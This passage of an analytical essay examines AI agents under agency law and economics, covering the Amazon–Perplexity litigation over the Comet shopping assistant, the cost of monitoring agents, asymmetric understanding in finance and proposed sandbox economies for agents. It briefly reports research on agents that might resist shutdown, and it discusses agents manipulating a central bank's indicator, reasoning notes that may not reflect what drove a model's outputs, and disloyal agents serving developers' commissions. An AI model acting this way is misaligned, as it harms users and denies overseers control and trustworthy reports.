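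Agency law also expects an agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask what they mean. Kolt mentions proposals to make AI agents uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. Each question uses some of the time that the owner hoped to save by delegating. If the agent's reading of an instruction is right with probability $p$, a wrong reading costs $L$ and an interruption costs $c$, it should ask when

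$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If the agent's reading is 90 per cent likely to be right and an interruption costs $5 of the owner's time, the agent should ask about a possible $200 mistake but not a $20 one. The rule is only as good as the agent's estimate of $p$, so an agent that is confident in a wrong reading won't ask.

### Social ability and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In European share markets, firms have to mark the orders that algorithms generate and identify both the algorithm and the person responsible. Online shops have no comparable system. A central issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account.

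Before Perplexity released its assistant, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not be allowed to use Amazon's shop, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of the shop while the case continued. The order never took effect, because Perplexity appealed and the courts suspended it, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm.

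On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced", and concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon.

This conclusion depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court didn't choose between these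 comparisons.

At the hearing in June, one judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report on Stockopedia. The digital-rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in a brief, points out that the court could rule without answering the question. Ropes & Gray stress that the decision is narrow. A court might decide differently about an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers, even if it had the same abilities and instructions.

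Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue actions by agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, but its August ruling had left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a private contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

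The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

Amazon has a better case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for excluding them. A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can slow it down, check for fraud or ask for a signed mandate. But a shop that can turn away every outside agent can also protect itself from comparison shopping. The appeals court seems to have had this in mind when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

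Identifying an AI agent's principal doesn't settle what the agent may agree to. Kolt explains that under agency law, human agents can usually delegate work to a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. Kolt asks whether AI agents should follow the same rule, including when they hire people. A signed mandate could state whether an AI agent may delegate, but it couldn't as easily rule out tacit collusion, which requires no agreement.

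### Responsibility and the law of agency

The 1995 definition describes how a system behaves, but responsibility depends on other facts, such as who gave the instructions, who could have prevented the harm and who had promised what to whom. Comet's assistant, for example, has the same properties whether the law holds the user, Perplexity or nobody responsible for what it does. Both sides of a dispute can also cite an agent's autonomy. The owner of a shopping agent may argue that the agent chose the purchase alone, and the seller may reply that the owner chose to let it make purchases.

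The appeals court remarked that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do. Kolt looks for guidance in the common law of agency and in economists' work on the principal-agent problem, though neither applies automatically. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law from 2006, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are classed as instruments of the people who use them, though only "at present". Kolt therefore uses agency law to analyse the problems, without arguing that it already governs software.

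Agency law is useful partly because it deals with unequal information. A human agent must tell the principal facts the principal would want to know, including the agent's own breaches of duty. A shop owner would likewise want an AI agent running the shop to report that it had forgotten a delivery. However, the legal duty depends on what the agent knows or should know, and researchers can't yet reliably establish what a language model "knows".

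Agency law also requires loyalty. Human agents may not profit from their principals' transactions, help the other side, compete with their principals or misuse confidential information. If a shopping agent's developer earns a commission from some sellers, the user may end up with the wrong product even though the agent itself gains nothing. Kolt suggests that the law could presume disloyalty, so that an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user.

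The usual remedies for these problems work less well for AI agents. An owner can motivate a human manager with a share of the profit, but software doesn't necessarily respond to money. Developers could in principle build an agent that valued its own funds, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve. Bonuses also can't fix the many AI agent failures that come from a lack of competence.

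Monitoring takes too long when an agent acts quickly and often. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 33 hours. Suppose the owner checks a random sample of $n$ instead. If a share $q$ of the purchases are bad, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If one purchase in a hundred is bad, an owner who checks a sample of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a bad one, and needs to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Kolt points out that they may have the same faults. An advantage of software is that developers can make it keep a far more detailed record than a human employee would.

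The third difficulty is enforcement. A principal can dismiss an AI agent, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it, and Kolt cites research on agents that might resist being shut down. Fines, prison and disgrace matter to an agent's developer and owner, but not to a program that doesn't value money or freedom. Kolt therefore proposes sharing liability among the people and companies that design, operate and use agents.

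Treating software as a legal agent could even make it harder to hold anyone liable. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If a shop's human buyer has a limit of $500 but orders $5,000 worth of cola, and the wholesaler had no reason to think the buyer was authorised to do so, the shop may escape the contract and the wholesaler can pursue the buyer. If the buyer is a program, the wholesaler has nobody to pursue. Treating the program as the shop's tool lets the wholesaler hold the shop liable, but the shop then bears the risk of behaviour that only the developer could have prevented.

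Kolt also wants AI agents to serve society as well as their users, for example by not buying products that do great harm to the environment. This is hard to reconcile with the loyalty to users that Kolt takes from agency law. A firm might reasonably object if its purchasing agent paid more for a cleaner supplier without asking. Kolt leaves open how agents should weigh such interests. Legislators could settle some of these conflicts by banning the harmful products, so that agents wouldn't have to choose between their users and the public.

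### Prediction without explanation

An owner who takes the intentional stance can predict that a shop agent aiming for a profit will order more cola when cola sells well. A mechanical explanation traces how the program turned its input into the order. Brunnermeier points out that engineers can record everything that happens in a neural network, but often can't use the records to explain faithfully why it made a complex decision. If a model rejects a loan application, for instance, the bank may find out which change would have reversed the decision without learning how the model reached it.

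A wholesaler deciding what to offer an agent only needs to predict what it will do, but an engineer who has to stop a mistake from recurring usually needs to know something about the mechanism behind it, as Knight's staff found. Goals can also be a poor basis for prediction. Nobody would guess from an agent's goal of choosing a suitable stapler that it would favour the top row of the page. Allouah and colleagues' statistical model predicts this effect without explaining it.

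Kolt counts access to an agent's written reasoning as one way in which AI agents are more transparent than people, but also cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always include what influenced a language model's output. Researchers therefore need to test the written reasoning before using it to explain an agent's behavior, as Fish and colleagues tested their pricing agents' notes.

### Asymmetric understanding

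Brunnermeier wrote for a meeting of central bankers in August 2026 and was concerned with agents that people can neither explain nor predict. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side knows something that the other doesn't. For example, a used-car dealer may know that the gearbox is failing, but the buyer would understand the problem if the dealer disclosed it. Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for cases where disclosure wouldn't help, because the agent's decision rule doesn't translate into human concepts. If an agent bought a share because of a pattern in 4,000 variables that matched no human concept, investors wouldn't know what it had detected even if it published every number.

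On this account, AI agents that no expert can interpret endanger trust. Nobody understands all of finance, but people can rely on auditors, rating agencies and supervisors who each understand part of it. Together, people therefore understand more than any one person does. With such an agent, they have nobody to rely on. They also can't write a contract that rules out a wrong aim if they can't describe or detect it.

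Brunnermeier's first proposal is to divide financial markets into segments so that a human fallback remains. For instance, part of the bond market might be reserved for trades between people, who could keep trading if agents brought the rest to a standstill.

The second proposal is for central banks to adopt simpler and blunter rules. Suppose a central bank buys bonds whenever a formula based on twelve indicators passes a threshold. An agent that worked out the formula might manipulate one indicator to trigger the purchases, then sell its bonds to the bank. If the bank bought a fixed amount every month, the agent would have no threshold to aim for.

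Brunnermeier also recommends less strategic ambiguity, the practice of keeping intentions vague so that markets can't exploit them. Only genuine randomness would remain robust, presumably because an agent could find the pattern behind vague statements.

But the gap in understanding is probably not as deep or as new as the argument requires. Few investors could follow a hedge fund's statistical models, and experienced traders often can't explain their own hunches. People still deal with these funds and traders by looking at their record, guessing their aims and limiting how much they stand to lose. Brunnermeier accepts that explainability comes in degrees and that language models learn their picture of the world from human writing, which makes wholly alien concepts less likely. Experiments by Calvano and colleagues made even Q-learning sellers, which learn nothing from human writing, fairly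 intelligible.

Brunnermeier's account of trust suggests the reply that somebody at the hedge fund can explain its model to a supervisor, while nobody may be able to explain an AI agent. Calvano and colleagues also had access to the algorithms and could rerun the market, which an ordinary counterparty can't do. The danger therefore remains despite the objection, but it depends on how much access supervisors have to the agents and how well they can test them.

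Brunnermeier calls the policy ideas speculative and presents them as preparation for an adverse scenario. He expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh its risks. A human fallback seems worth having even if that scenario is unlikely, since it would also help in an ordinary computer failure. The case for blunter central-bank rules is weaker, because they fit ordinary conditions less well and help only if agents learn to exploit finer rules.

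### A separate economy for agents

Whereas Brunnermeier would set aside a market for people, researchers at Google DeepMind have considered setting one aside for agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by whether people planned them and by how permeable they are, meaning how far events inside can affect the human economy and the reverse. Some examples make the combinations clearer:

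| | Barely permeable | Highly permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | a simulated market for testing agents | a market that regulators design for agents and connect to ordinary shops and banks |
| Unplanned | agents that trade mostly with one another because trading with people is impractical | agents that buy and sell in today's markets |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, the agent economy will be unplanned and highly permeable. They worry mainly that a crash among agents could spread to the human economy, and they cite the flash crash of 2010 as a warning. As one remedy, they discuss a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. If the price of computing time collapsed inside the sandbox, for example, supervisors could limit the exchange before the losses affected anyone's savings. The separation can't be complete, because a sandbox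 with no contact with the outside would be useless.

The currency would also let agents settle conflicts between their users by bidding. In one of the paper's scenarios, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. Suppose the room is worth 30 credits more than the next best option to the first user, and 50 credits more to the second. If the second assistant pays 40 credits to the first assistant to give way, both users are 10 credits better off, and the first assistant can spend the 40 credits on something that matters more to its user.

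Whether such an auction is fair depends on how many credits each user starts with. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction, each with an equal number of clamshells to bid. Giving every user the same number of credits would follow the same principle. If users could buy more credits, the auction would favour the rich, as ordinary markets do.

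Users with equal credits would still bargain unequally if one had a more capable assistant. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. In the example, a weak assistant might give up the room for 31 credits, leaving its user with a gain of 1 and the other user with a gain of 19. People with better assistants would have this advantage in every negotiation, and assistants may negotiate very often.

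It is also unclear who would issue the currency, decide each user's allowance and supervise the exchange in such an economy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is. If most shops accepted agents only through the sandbox, each shop would have a reason to take agents' dollars directly, because it could win extra sales. Amazon decided on its own to keep Muse out.

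A government could forbid trade outside the sandbox, but sellers and agents can operate from other countries. A large technology company could more easily impose the system on its own agents. It would then control the money its customers' agents use to bargain, including with its competitors' agents and shops.
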